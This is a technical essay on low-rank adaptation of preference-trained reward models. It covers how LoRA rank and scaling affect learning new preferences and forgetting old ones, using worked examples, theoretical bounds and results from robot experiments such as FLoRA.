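# Low-Rank Adaptation of Reward Models: How Rank and Scaling Affect Learning New Preferences and Keeping Old Ones

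## Reward models, low-rank adapters and what forgetting means

A reward model is a learned function that scores behaviour according to human preferences. Its input may be a chatbot's answer or a few seconds of a robot's movement, and its output is a number. Engineers build reward models because much of what people want from a machine is hard to write as a formula. A reinforcement learning algorithm can then use the reward model to adjust the chatbot or robot until its behaviour scores well.

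A reward model may need to learn new preferences because its user's preferences change or a new user has different ones. For example, a robot may have learned to close a drawer, and its new owner may want it to do so from the right-hand side. Full fine-tuning trains all the reward model's weights on the new preferences, which can damage what it learned from the old ones. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights unchanged and trains two small matrices beside each weight matrix. Users must choose the rank, which sets the size of those matrices, and a factor that scales their contribution. Either choice could affect how well the model learns the new preferences and how much of the old ones it keeps, and separating their effects takes some care.

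### Learning a reward from comparisons

The robot version of the training method comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). A person watches two clips of a simulated robot, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one or calls a tie. Each clip shows a segment, which is a sequence of observations and actions. The reward model assigns a number to each step, and the segment's score R is the sum of those numbers.

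To turn two scores into a prediction about the person's choice, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

P(segment 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = σ(R₁ − R₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

In the same way, the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Training then adjusts the weights to minimise the cross-entropy loss, −y log P − (1 − y) log(1 − P), where y is 1 if the person chose segment 1, 0 if they chose segment 2 and 0.5 for a tie. When there is a clear winner, the loss reduces to −log σ(R_winner − R_loser).

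If one segment of three steps has rewards 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, and another has 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, their sums are 2.0 and 0.5. The difference of 1.5 gives a predicted probability of σ(1.5) = 0.82 that a person prefers the first segment. The loss is 0.20 if the person does prefer it and 1.70 if they prefer the other. The slope of the loss with respect to the score difference has size 0.18 in the first case and 0.82 in the second, so a label that contradicts the current reward produces a gradient about four and a half times as large as one that agrees with it. During adaptation, new preferences that contradict the old reward therefore produce the largest updates.

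The loss depends only on the sum of the rewards over each segment. *FLoRA* (Marta, Holk and colleagues, 2025), which adapts robot reward models with LoRA, used segments of 50 steps. Over 50 steps, an average gap of 0.03 per step produces the same difference of 1.5, so small changes to the rewards of individual steps can reverse a comparison.

A language reward model differs mainly in how the score is computed. In the usual design, a small linear layer on top of a language model converts the internal state at the last token of the response into one score for the whole response. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives code for this design. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) notes that the standard recipe does not use the outputs at earlier tokens, either in training or in scoring. The loss is again −log σ(score of the chosen response − score of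 the rejected one). If the two segments above were two answers to a question, with scores 2.0 and 0.5, the figures in the calculation would be the same. The summed version is still used for robots and other agents, and it appears unchanged in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026).

The loss depends on the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to both doesn't change it. The data therefore determine the gaps between rewards but not their absolute level. OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), shifts the finished reward so that human-written demonstrations average zero. Christiano and colleagues normalised theirs to zero mean and constant standard deviation. Subtracting a model's raw scores before adaptation from its raw scores afterwards is therefore not a valid measure of forgetting, because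 a uniform drop of 10 points would leave the model's preferences unchanged.

### What the adapter adds

A neural network consists largely of weight matrices, each of which multiplies the numbers coming out of the layer before. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed to freeze each such matrix W₀, of size d × k, and to learn a correction beside it:

W = W₀ + (α/r) BA

Here B has size d × r and A has size r × k. The rank r is the width of the bottleneck between them, so the correction BA has rank at most r and can respond to at most r independent directions in the layer's input. The scaling factor α is a constant that the engineer picks, and BA is multiplied by α/r, the effective scale.

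Hu and colleagues initialize A with random values and B with zeros. The product BA is then zero, so the adapted network initially computes the same outputs as the frozen one. A reward model already trained on preferences therefore begins adaptation with its old reward and moves away from it. If A also started at zero, neither matrix would ever change, because each one's gradient is multiplied by the other.

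LoRA trains fewer parameters because B and A together have r(d + k) entries, whereas a full correction to a d × k matrix has d × k. At rank 16, a 256 × 256 layer has 8,192 trainable parameters instead of 65,536, or 12.5%. A 4096 × 4096 layer, a size common in language models, has 131,072 instead of 16.8 million, or 0.8%. The survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) describes LoRA as the standard approach to fine-tuning large models efficiently. LoRA's reputation for efficiency comes from networks with layers of the larger size.

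Robot reward models are of the first kind. Marta and colleagues trained rank-16 adapters on one with three hidden layers of 256 units. Rank 16 restricts a model this small much less than it would restrict a language model, since a rank-128 adapter for a 256 × 256 layer would have as many trainable parameters as the layer itself. In *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by contrast, Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues (2024) attached adapters only to the attention matrices of large language models and trained less than 0.1% of all parameters.

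Marta and colleagues argue that fewer trainable parameters lower the risk of overfitting to a small set of preferences. That is reasonable, but the parameter count alone gives the argument limited support. The smaller preference set in their drawer-closing task has 200 comparisons, so even one 256 × 256 layer at rank 16 has about 40 trainable parameters for every label. If such an adapter avoids overfitting, the reason must be something other than a shortage of parameters.

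### Rank and scale move together

Hu and colleagues also set α to the first rank they tried and then did not tune it, a practice that others adopted and that complicates most later comparisons of rank. They reasoned that, with the Adam optimiser, changing α has roughly the same effect as changing the learning rate, so they saw little point in tuning both. They expected dividing by r to spare them from retuning whenever they changed the rank.

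Suppose a researcher follows this habit, fixes α at 16 and compares several ranks.

| Rank r | Effective scale α/r at α = 16 | Trainable numbers, 256 × 256 layer | Trainable numbers, 4096 × 4096 layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1,024 (1.6%) | 16,384 (0.1%) |
| 8 | 2 | 4,096 (6.3%) | 65,536 (0.4%) |
| 16 | 1 | 8,192 (12.5%) | 131,072 (0.8%) |
| 32 | 0.5 | 16,384 (25%) | 262,144 (1.6%) |

Going from rank 2 to rank 32 multiplies the adapter's size by 16 and divides its effective scale by 16. If the rank-32 model then forgets less, the cause could be either the added capacity or the smaller scale. Equal forgetting would be only weak evidence that rank doesn't matter, because the two effects may have cancelled out.

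It makes sense to reduce the multiplier as r grows, because BA is a sum of r terms, one for each column of B and the matching row of A, and more terms can add up to a bigger correction. But 1/r may not be the right amount. A variant called rank-stabilised LoRA divides by √r instead, which would reduce the scale by a factor of 4 over the same range of ranks. To isolate the effect of rank, a study needs to vary the two settings separately, or at least report both. Marta and colleagues compared these same four ranks. They report that they set α to the initial rank, 16, and did not adjust it further, but they do not state outright that it stayed at 16 while the rank changed.

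### Two starting points

"Adapting a reward model with LoRA" can describe two quite different jobs.

In the first case, the frozen network is a language model that has not yet been trained on preference data. For InstructGPT, OpenAI took a language model already fine-tuned on human-written demonstrations, removed the final layer that produces word predictions and trained the rest to output a reward. *The Alignment Ceiling* (2023) describes the common case as a language model with an "initially untrained value head". Sidahmed and colleagues likewise started from language models and used LoRA to turn them into reward models. Because the adapter is learning the first set of preferences, there are no old ones to forget, though it may disturb the network's general knowledge of language.

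In the second job, the frozen network is already a working reward model. Marta and colleagues first trained theirs on 500 comparisons for simulated walking and running tasks, 5,000 for closing a drawer and 20,000 for pressing a button. They then adapted it with 20 to 400 new comparisons, so in the button task the old comparisons outnumbered the new by at least 50 to 1. Retention can be studied only in this job, because the model has already learned preferences that it could forget. Most published rank comparisons for language reward models belong to the first job, so they measure only how well a model fits new preferences.

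### Why frozen weights do not protect old preferences

Since W₀ never changes during training, an engineer can always recover the old reward by switching the adapter off or, if it has been merged into the weights, by subtracting the correction, as Hu and colleagues suggest for moving between tasks. After full fine-tuning, recovering the old reward requires a saved copy of the original model.

LoRA doesn't preserve old preferences, at least while the adapter is on, because every input passes through W₀ plus the correction, including inputs that have nothing to do with the new preferences. Switching the adapter off doesn't help when a robot should close the drawer *and* do so from the right, since the same reward has to reflect both preferences at once.

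Suppose the old reward for a state is 2 if the drawer is closed and 0 if it is open, whichever side the arm is on. The new comparisons favour the right side, so the adapter learns to add 1.5 when the arm is on the right and subtract 1.5 when it is on the left. The frozen part still contributes 2 points for a closed drawer, but a closed drawer with the arm on the left now scores 0.5, while an open drawer with the arm on the right scores 1.5. In that comparison, the new preference outweighs the old one, even though none of the original weights have changed.

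Halving the multiplier on the finished adapter restores the old order, with the closed drawer on the left scoring 1.25 and the open drawer on the right 0.75. The new preference remains but is weaker. Between two closed drawers, the predicted probability of preferring the right side falls from 0.95 to 0.82. Halving α before training would not guarantee the same result, because the optimiser could offset this by making B and A larger.

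### Measuring what a model has forgotten

Forgetting is loss of performance on earlier preferences after training on later ones. Marta and colleagues call the severe case catastrophic reward forgetting, in which adaptation degrades the original reward so much that the robot performs its original task badly or not at all. Some loss may be what the user asked for. If the old data favoured fast movements and the new data favour slow ones, old comparisons between fast and slow should flip, but a measure of retention will count each flip as a failure. The worrying kind of forgetting is damage that the new preferences did not require, such as the robot leaving a drawer open.

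The most direct measure is pairwise accuracy on old pairs, the share of held-out comparisons from the first dataset in which the adapted model still scores the preferred item higher. The baseline is the model's accuracy before adaptation, which may be well short of 100%. OpenAI's reward models for InstructGPT predicted the choices of the labellers who supplied their training data 72.4% of the time, and those labellers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. Accuracy also doesn't measure the margin between scores. In the toy case with the halved multiplier, accuracy does not change even though the gap between a drawer closed from the left and an open one with the arm on the right shrinks from 2 to 0.5.

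A second measure is the return on the original task. Researchers train a robot's policy, the rule by which it picks actions, on the adapted reward, then add up the original reward that the policy collects. This measure comes closest to what an owner cares about, but Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that it can mislead. The return can be low because the reinforcement learning algorithm failed to optimise a good reward, or high because the test environment never exposes a flaw in the reward. The second problem occurs with the toy robot at the full multiplier. Its highest-scoring state is a drawer closed from the right, so a well-trained policy closes the drawer and the original return looks perfect. If an obstacle prevents the robot from closing it from the right, the best remaining option under the adapted reward is to leave the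 drawer open.

To avoid training a policy at all, Gleave and colleagues devised the EPIC distance (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which compares two reward functions directly. Some differences between rewards have no effect on the best behaviour, and EPIC discards them in two stages. The first removes "potential shaping", a bonus for entering certain states that the reward takes back when the agent leaves them. For a transition from state s to state s′ under action a, with discount factor γ, the method replaces the reward R by

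C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + mean of { γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) }

where S, A and S′ are states and actions drawn at random. Any shaping term cancels out of this expression, and so does any constant shift. The second stage computes the correlation ρ between the two transformed rewards over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution, and converts it into a distance:

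D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The EPIC distance D lies between 0 and 1. It is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exactly opposed ones. Multiplying an entire reward by a positive constant does not change D, but changing an adapter's effective scale does, because that scale multiplies only the correction.

The three measures can disagree about the same model. In the toy case, assume that the four combinations of open or closed and left or right are equally common:

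| Multiplier on the finished adapter | Probability of preferring the right side, drawer closed in both | Old closed-versus-open pairs ordered correctly | Drawer closed by the best policy | EPIC distance from the old reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 100% | yes | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 100% | yes | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 75% | yes | 0.47 |

EPIC detects the change first, but a positive distance doesn't prove harm, because part of the distance here comes from the preference the user wanted to add. Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits how much return a policy can lose by optimising one reward in place of the other, but they don't prove that a large distance implies any loss. The limit is also loose, because it contains the factor 16/(1 − γ), which is 1,600 at the common discount of γ = 0.99.

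The distance also depends on the transitions used to compute it. EPIC's invariance to scale, shift and shaping, restated in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025), holds for any two reward functions. But *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC's first stage evaluates a learned reward on transitions unlike any in its training data, where its values may be inaccurate. A reward model adapted on 200 comparisons is trained on few transitions that reflect the new preference, so part of a measured distance may come from states that the robot would never reach.

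## Theory: what rank and scaling can and cannot limit

An adapter's rank caps both the number of input directions it can respond to in a layer and the number of output directions it can change. If two inputs differ only in directions that the matrix A maps to zero, the adapter adds the same vector to the layer's output for both.

Rank doesn't cap the size of the correction, since even a rank-one matrix can have entries in the thousands. The size depends on the effective scale α/r and on how large B and A become. The training data and the optimiser, rather than rank or scaling, determine which directions the correction takes.

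### A layer with one output

The final layer of a reward model outputs a single number, so its weight matrix and the update BA each have one row. The rank of BA is therefore at most one, however large r is. If the layer has 256 inputs, a rank-16 adapter trains 4,112 parameters to adjust 256 weights, but a rank-1 adapter can make every possible adjustment. For example, it can subtract twice the original weights, which reverses every preference the model has learned.

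Higher rank can therefore expand the range of possible updates only in earlier layers, and only because the network is nonlinear. If everything above a hidden layer were linear, the reward would be q·h, where h is the layer's output and q is a fixed vector. Changing the layer's weights by ΔW would then change the reward by q·ΔWx, where x is the layer's input. This is one row of weights applied to x, and a rank-one ΔW could produce any such row. In a real network, later units respond differently to different inputs, so q might differ between an open drawer and a closed one. A higher-rank update can then make separate adjustments for the two cases.

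### Two preferences and one direction

A reward with two inputs is enough to distinguish an update's size from its rank. The first input measures how far the drawer is closed, and the second measures how far right the arm is. The old reward has weights (1, 0), so it depends only on the drawer. Adaptation adds s·(0, 1), where s is the total size of the update, regardless of how much comes from the effective scale and how much from the trained entries.

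In an old pair, the preferred clip closes the drawer 1 unit further but leaves the arm 0.5 units further left. The difference between the clips is (1, −0.5), so the adapted reward gives the preferred clip a margin of 1 − 0.5s. In a new pair, the preferred clip has the arm 1 unit further right and the drawer 0.2 units less closed, so the difference is (−0.2, 1) and the margin is s − 0.2. The Bradley–Terry model converts each margin into a predicted probability that a person makes the recorded choice.

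| Update size s | Old margin | Old probability | New margin | New probability | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.875 | 0.71 | 0.05 | 0.51 | both |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.8 | 0.69 | both |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0.38 | 2.8 | 0.94 | new only |

The model ranks both pairs correctly only when s lies between 0.2 and 2. The update has rank one throughout, so lowering the rank could not have prevented the failure at s = 3.

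Training on the new pair alone would not stop at s = 2 either. Its loss, −log σ(s − 0.2), keeps falling as s grows, and at s = 2 the slope is still −0.14. Something else has to limit s, such as early stopping, a penalty on large weights or some old pairs in the training data.

An update in a better direction, s·(0.5, 1), would remove the conflict, and it also has rank one. It leaves the old margin at exactly 1 for every s because its effects on the drawer and the arm cancel out in that pair. The new margin becomes 0.9s − 0.2, so any s above 0.23 ranks both pairs correctly.

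No choice of r or α lets a reward model satisfy two labels that directly contradict each other. Suppose the new owner prefers the other clip in the old pair. The margin for that label is −(1 − 0.5s), the negative of the old margin, so the two margins can't both be positive. This holds for a reward model of any rank, because it must give each clip a single score. If training weights the two labels equally, the model does best by scoring the clips equally and predicting 0.5 for each label, which loses the old preference.

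### Scaling before and after training

Halving a finished adapter's scale can restore the old order. If training ended at s = 3, halving would give s = 1.5, with margins of 0.25 and 1.3, and the reward model would again rank both pairs correctly. This needs no retraining, so an engineer can try several multipliers and compare accuracy on held-out old and new pairs.

Setting α before training works differently, because the optimiser can compensate. Write c for the effective scale and G for the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's full weight matrix. The gradient for B is then cGAᵀ. Since B starts at zero, the first step of plain gradient descent at learning rate η makes B equal to −ηcGAᵀ, and the adapter's contribution becomes

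cBA = −ηc²GAᵀA

Halving α therefore cuts the first change to the layer to a quarter. With the Adam optimiser, which largely removes the gradient's overall size from each step, halving α roughly halves that change. A lower α slows the adapter but doesn't restrict where it can end up, because doubling the matrix B exactly cancels the halving of α. If training continues until the new pair reaches the same loss, s is 3 again and the old pair is still reversed. A lower α limits the final update only when combined with a fixed number of steps or with weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at each step and so makes a larger B harder to sustain.

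Shrinking a finished update doesn't always help retention. In *Take Only What You Need*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained CLIP, which matches images with text, on ten image-classification tasks in turn, using CoDyRA, their variant of LoRA that removes unneeded rank during training. They then scaled the combined update and tested the model on three datasets outside the sequence. Average accuracy was 56.2% with no update, 56.6% at half strength and 58.0% at full strength. The new training had improved the older abilities, so halving the update lost most of the gain.

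### A bound based on size

Lu and colleagues also derived an upper limit on forgetting. They defined forgetting F as the rise in the loss ℓ on old data when a weight matrix changes by ΔW, and assumed that ℓ is L-smooth near the original weights. This means that its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. Then

F ≤ ‖∇ℓ‖ ‖ΔW‖ + (L/2) ‖ΔW‖², with ‖ΔW‖ ≤ √ρ ‖B‖₂ ‖A‖₂

Here ‖ΔW‖ is the square root of the sum of ΔW's squared entries, ρ is the actual rank of the update, and ‖B‖₂ is the largest factor by which B can stretch a vector. If the norms of B and A stay constant, lowering the rank lowers the limit.

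The proof starts from the slope of the old loss in the direction of the update, then replaces that slope with its largest possible value, which discards the direction. For the old pair in the example, the update (0, 1) raises the loss by 0.16, within a limit of 0.46. The longer update (0.5, 1) has a higher limit, 0.53, but doesn't raise the loss.

The formula for ΔW also leaves out the scaling factor. Lu and colleagues set α equal to the initial rank in CoDyRA, which makes the multiplier 1. With the usual multiplier restored and all r dimensions in use, the limit on the update's norm is (α/r)√r ‖B‖₂ ‖A‖₂. If r rises from 2 to 32 while the norms of B and A stay the same, this limit rises by a factor of 4 when α/r is constant, falls by a factor of 4 when α is constant, and doesn't change in rank-stabilised LoRA. The bound therefore gives no general reason to expect more forgetting at higher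 rank, because it depends on how α changes with r.

In Lu and colleagues' CLIP experiments, weight decay kept the norms of B and A nearly constant across ranks. The norm of the update grew by 77%, from 4.21 at rank 1 to 7.44 at rank 16, while the formula would have allowed growth of 300%. Forgetting was 14.9% for ordinary LoRA at rank 16 and 1.9% for CoDyRA. Lu and colleagues attribute this gap to rank minimisation, but the size of the updates is at least as plausible an explanation. CoDyRA's updates had an average rank of 8.3 and a norm of 3.22, about half the norm of 6.25 for ordinary LoRA at rank 8.

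Another experiment by Lu and colleagues better separates the effect of rank from that of update norm. They retrained adapters of five ranks on a single task, with a penalty that held the norm of every update near 3.8, and averaged the results over three seeds.

| Rank | Gain on the new task (points) | Forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.4 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 22.9 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 24.9 | −0.16 |
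| 8 | 24.9 | 0.20 |
| 16 | 22.9 | 0.10 |

Rank 1 learned the least and forgot the most, which is evidence against the idea that low rank protects old knowledge. From rank 4 upwards, forgetting differed between ranks about as much as it did between seeds. Lu and colleagues suggest that a rank-1 update concentrates on directions that many tasks share. To test this, they compared the gradients of different tasks and found an average overlap (absolute cosine) of 0.032 for the strongest direction of each gradient and 0.025 for the full gradients. The difference fits their explanation, but it is small.

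Without the penalty, the effect of rank depended on where the adapters were. On a dataset of textures, raising the rank from 4 to 16 increased forgetting from 5.0 to 8.2 points when every part of CLIP had adapters, but reduced it from 3.5 to 2.0 points when only the text encoder had them.

Two of the bound's assumptions are doubtful for a reward model. The first is that the loss is smooth with an L small enough for the bound to be useful. The Bradley–Terry loss is smooth in the margin, since its second derivative never exceeds 1/4. But a robot reward model sums rewards over a segment, and with 50 steps the gradient of the margin can be 50 times as large as in a one-step comparison. The part of L that grows with the square of that gradient can then be 2,500 times as large. The bound would still hold, but it would be too loose to help choose a rank. If the network uses ReLU units, whose slope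 jumps at zero, the gradient can also jump, and there may be no finite L.

The second is that B and A keep constant norms. Lu and colleagues used weight decay to achieve this. Without weight decay, a reward model trained on a few hundred preferences may behave like the example, where a pair that the model already ranks correctly keeps increasing the margin.

Even a tight bound would apply to the loss, not to the order of the scores. In the example, the old loss rises as soon as s moves away from zero, but the order doesn't change until s reaches 2.

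### When the tasks point in different directions

Direction is the subject of Steele (2026), in *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*. For each task, Steele considers the gradient subspace, the set of directions that the gradients span during training. The minimum principal angle θ is the smallest angle between any direction in one task's subspace and any direction in the other's. It is 0° if the tasks share a direction and 90° if the subspaces are orthogonal. Steele proposes that forgetting follows

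F = a(1 − cos²θ) + b

where a and b are constants fitted to data. Rank doesn't appear in the formula, and Steele claims that forgetting becomes nearly independent of rank when the angle is large.

The argument rests on four assumptions:

- Each task's gradient subspace stays stable during training.
- Interference occurs mainly between consecutive tasks.
- The loss is locally smooth.
- At large angles, adapters use only a few of the dimensions available to them, whatever their nominal rank.

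Steele presents the last one as an observation and doesn't derive it. An entropy-based count of the dimensions in use averaged 1.3 for rank-16 adapters. If the other dimensions are unused, adding more should make little difference.

The strongest evidence comes from synthetic tasks, for which Steele generated gradient matrices with chosen angles between them. Across ranks 1 to 32, the standard deviation of forgetting was 0.84% of its mean. The two tests on real data covered only ranks 4, 8 and 16. A vision model learned ten groups of image classes from CIFAR-100 in turn, and a language model learned five text tasks from the GLUE benchmark.

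| Rank | Effective scale at α = 16 | Forgetting, CIFAR-100 | Forgetting, GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 8.6% | 8.8% |
| 8 | 2 | 13.5% | 11.1% |
| 16 | 1 | 12.7% | 10.8% |
| Coefficient of variation | | 18.5% | 9.9% |

Steele calls these results approximately rank-invariant. But forgetting on CIFAR-100 was 57% higher at rank 8 than at rank 4. Steele accepts that the data, from three ranks and five seeds, don't rule out a moderate effect. Because α stayed at 16, the effective scale fell by a factor of 4 as rank rose, which may have masked an effect of rank.

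Steele also allows that rank sometimes matters. The correlation between rank and forgetting was 0.68 when the angle between tasks was small and 0.12 when it was large. The change came at about 38°, a threshold that Steele found by experiment and could not derive.

The formula itself is harder to accept. The fitted value of a is 1.93, so predicted forgetting is greatest for orthogonal tasks, but an intermediate step in the derivation limits forgetting by a term proportional to cos θ, which is largest when tasks are aligned. The final step replaces this term with 1 − cos²θ, which is zero when tasks are aligned, and the replacement doesn't follow from the assumptions. Steele acknowledges that the sign comes from the fit and suggests that the more diverse tasks were also easier to forget. On CIFAR-100, the simple correlation between angle and forgetting was −0.51, the opposite of what the formula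 predicts, although six of the seven layers that Steele analysed separately had the expected sign.

For a reward model, the angle between the old and new gradient subspaces is informative only together with the sign of the overlap. If a new label contradicts an old one on the same two clips, the two gradients point in opposite directions along the same line. A subspace contains both directions of a line, so the angle between the subspaces is 0°, just as it would be if the new label repeated the old one. The fitted law therefore predicts the least forgetting in both cases, even though the contradictory label guarantees a conflict and the repeated one causes none. Classification tasks may not have this problem.

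The assumption of large angles is also uncertain. Steele's tasks involved different image classes or different text problems, but old and new preferences about a drawer may concern the same states of the same robot. In the worked example, the gradients of the old and new pairs are 52° apart, which is above Steele's threshold, but enough training on the new pair still reverses the old preference. How close real preference updates come to orthogonal has to be measured, and the sequential training experiments provide some measurements.

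### Random updates and learned ones

If an update had no preferred direction, its rank would hardly affect the old loss. The update's overlap with the gradient of that loss would average zero, and the average second-order term would depend only on the update's norm. Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard (2026) reach a similar result for a simplified transformer in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics*.

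Koubbi and colleagues model the tokens of a text as points on a sphere that move as they pass through the layers. A single attention head, with the same weights in every layer, pulls the points together into a cluster. An adapter perturbs those weights and can move the cluster, and the researchers use this displacement as a proxy for forgetting. They don't model how training produces the adapter.

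For random Gaussian adapters, the displacement provably depends on the magnitude of the perturbation and on the spectral gaps of the pretrained weights, which are the distances between the largest eigenvalue and the others. Two random adapters with the same magnitude therefore have the same expected effect, even if their ranks differ. In an experiment that added random matrices of ranks 4 to 256 to Qwen 3 0.6B, a small language model, next-token loss on a base dataset rose sharply once the norm of the perturbation was large enough, and rank made no visible difference.

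When Koubbi and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on the same model, the norm still mattered, but rank now had an effect too. They think the difference arises because training favours particular directions. They compared the learned updates with the strongest direction of each pretrained value matrix in the attention heads. The overlap was consistently greater than for a random update of the same rank, and at ranks 8 and 32 it grew during training. Because the overlap is scored relative to a random update of equal rank, a high score at low rank needn't mean a large absolute overlap.

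A second theorem covers a fixed, non-random update. The cluster's direction is stable if

gap + a > 2‖b‖ + ‖E‖

where gap is the distance between the two largest eigenvalues and a is now the part of the update that reinforces the dominant direction. The vector b is the part that tilts the dominant direction towards the others, and E is the part that acts only among the others. The condition doesn't contain rank, though rank can affect it indirectly. Koubbi and colleagues note that a higher-rank update can cause more forgetting when it reaches directions whose eigenvalues are close to the largest. A low-rank update aimed at such a direction could also do damage, so the theorem doesn't imply that lowering the rank is safe.

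These theorems apply to few real networks. They require layers to share weights, and the stability condition also requires symmetric matrices with a clear leading eigenvalue. When Koubbi and colleagues examined Llama 2 7B, very few of its attention layers appeared to meet these assumptions. The robot reward model of Marta and colleagues fits them even less, since it is not a transformer.

A language reward model has attention layers, but the proxy for forgetting fits it poorly because the model's score depends on the final token's representation only through one row of weights. The representation could drift far at right angles to that row without changing any preference, while a small drift along the row could reverse many.

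## Robot experiments: adapting a trained reward model to a new preference

Only experiments on trained reward models can show the size and direction of the update that a few hundred preferences will produce. Marta and colleagues appear to have run the only study that varies both rank and scaling while tracking old and new preferences. In all six simulated tasks, their method, FLoRA, preserved more of the original behaviour than full fine-tuning did. The reason is much less clear, and the tests of rank and scaling cover only one simulated robot.

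### How FLoRA works

FLoRA starts from a reward network that has already learned the original task from comparisons. Adaptation then repeats a short loop:

1. Freeze the network's weights and attach an adapter to each of its three hidden layers. Marta and colleagues used rank 16 and an effective scale of 1.
2. Let the robot act in a simulator, and score each step with the adapted reward.
3. Update the robot's policy at regular intervals with soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, so that it collects more of that reward.
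4. Every 20,000 steps (5,000 in the robot-arm tasks), take pairs of 50-step segments from the robot's behaviour and ask which segment is better. An ensemble of reward networks picks the pairs by how much its members disagree.
5. Train the adapters on all the new preferences so far with the Bradley–Terry loss, then return to step 2.

The policy starts from scratch in every experiment, although FLoRA would also work with a trained one, so the earliest comparisons show a robot that can't yet do much. In the example command that Marta and colleagues published with their code, a run with a two-legged walker collects 5 labels every 20,000 steps until it has 50. Labelling ends about a fifth of the way through the one million steps, and the policy then maximises a fixed reward for the rest of the run. During that time it may visit states unlike any in the new comparisons, where the reward depends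 on the frozen weights and whatever the adapter happens to add.

### Six simulated tasks

Marta and colleagues call the new preference a "style", because the robot should still do its original task but in a different way.

| Task | Original goal | Style | New comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | Walk forward on two legs | Hold the body higher | 50 or 100 |
| Cheetah | Run as fast as possible | Hold the head higher | 20 or 50 |
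| Quadruped | Walk on four legs | Hold the body higher | 50 or 100 |
| Button-Press | Press a button with a robot arm | Keep the arm off the left side | 200 or 400 |
| Button-Press-Wall | Press a button behind a wall | Keep the arm off the left side | 200 or 400 |
| Drawer-Close | Close a drawer with a robot arm | Keep the arm off the left side | 200 or 400 |

The first three tasks come from the DeepMind Control Suite and the others from Meta-World, two standard collections of simulated robot tasks. In the arm tasks, the style reward is a penalty for being on the left, so the best possible style return is 0. An arm that stays on the right gets this return even if it never touches the drawer, so the style return means little without the original return.

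A program supplied the labels for the simulated tasks. It added up the rewards in each segment and chose the segment with the higher total, but gave the wrong answer about 10% of the time. A set of 200 comparisons would contain about 20 wrong labels.

Marta and colleagues compared FLoRA with three methods that train every weight in the reward network:

- **Full fine-tuning** uses only the new comparisons.
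- **Co-training** uses the new comparisons together with the dataset from pretraining, which a robot's owner may not have.
- **SURF** generates extra training data from the new comparisons. It lets the reward model label additional pairs when the model is at least 99% confident, and it crops 60-step segments to 50 steps to make new versions of labelled pairs.

### Returns on the original task and the new style

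The table shows the average returns that Marta and colleagues reported over five training runs with different random seeds. Higher is better in every column.

| Task and new comparisons | Original, FLoRA | Original, full fine-tuning | Style, FLoRA | Style, full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer-Close, 200 | 3576 ± 927 | 2971 ± 854 | −94 ± 41 | −18 ± 15 |
| Drawer-Close, 400 | 4622 ± 59 | 3412 ± 991 | −3.87 ± 2.1 | −10.65 ± 5.38 |
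| Button-Press, 200 | 1044 ± 449 | 210 ± 45 | −13 ± 2.69 | −22 ± 6.13 |
| Button-Press, 400 | 1825 ± 661 | 1290 ± 512 | −4.40 ± 1.81 | −7.41 ± 1.77 |
| Button-Press-Wall, 200 | 1134 ± 449 | 393 ± 78 | −14 ± 1.27 | −18 ± 3.87 |
| Button-Press-Wall, 400 | 1645 ± 628 | 727 ± 219 | −13.40 ± 12.3 | −4.87 ± 0.73 |
| Walker, 50 | 482 ± 243 | 328 ± 144 | 633 ± 213 | 722 ± 112 |
| Walker, 100 | 686 ± 75 | 333 ± 138 | 917 ± 46 | 864 ± 71 |
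| Cheetah, 20 | 429 ± 98 | 210 ± 50 | −92 ± 43 | −56 ± 65 |
| Cheetah, 50 | 450 ± 52 | 319 ± 107 | −41 ± 23 | −45 ± 16 |
| Quadruped, 50 | 166 ± 37 | 99 ± 57 | 861 ± 7 | 806 ± 55 |
| Quadruped, 100 | 191 ± 55 | 118 ± 41 | 870 ± 6 | 844 ± 43 |

FLoRA had the higher original return in all 12 conditions. Its style return was higher in eight and lower in four, and three of those four used the smaller number of comparisons.

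In one of the three, Drawer-Close with 200 comparisons, FLoRA's original return was 20% higher than full fine-tuning's, but its style penalty was about five times as large. With 400 comparisons, FLoRA did better on both. Walker and Cheetah followed the same pattern. With 20 comparisons, the Cheetah adapted with FLoRA kept about twice as much of its original return but held its head lower. With 50, its original return was still higher, and the difference in style was much smaller than the spread between runs.

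In Drawer-Close with 200 comparisons, FLoRA has a lead of 605 in original return and a deficit of 76 in style return. Marta and colleagues don't define the ± values in their table, but their training curves show standard errors. If the table does too, the lead is about half the standard error of the difference, and the deficit is 1.7 standard errors. The evidence that FLoRA fitted the new preference less well in this condition is therefore stronger than the evidence that it kept more of the old one. This is still true if the ± values are standard deviations, in which case the lead is 1.1 standard errors and the deficit is 3.9.

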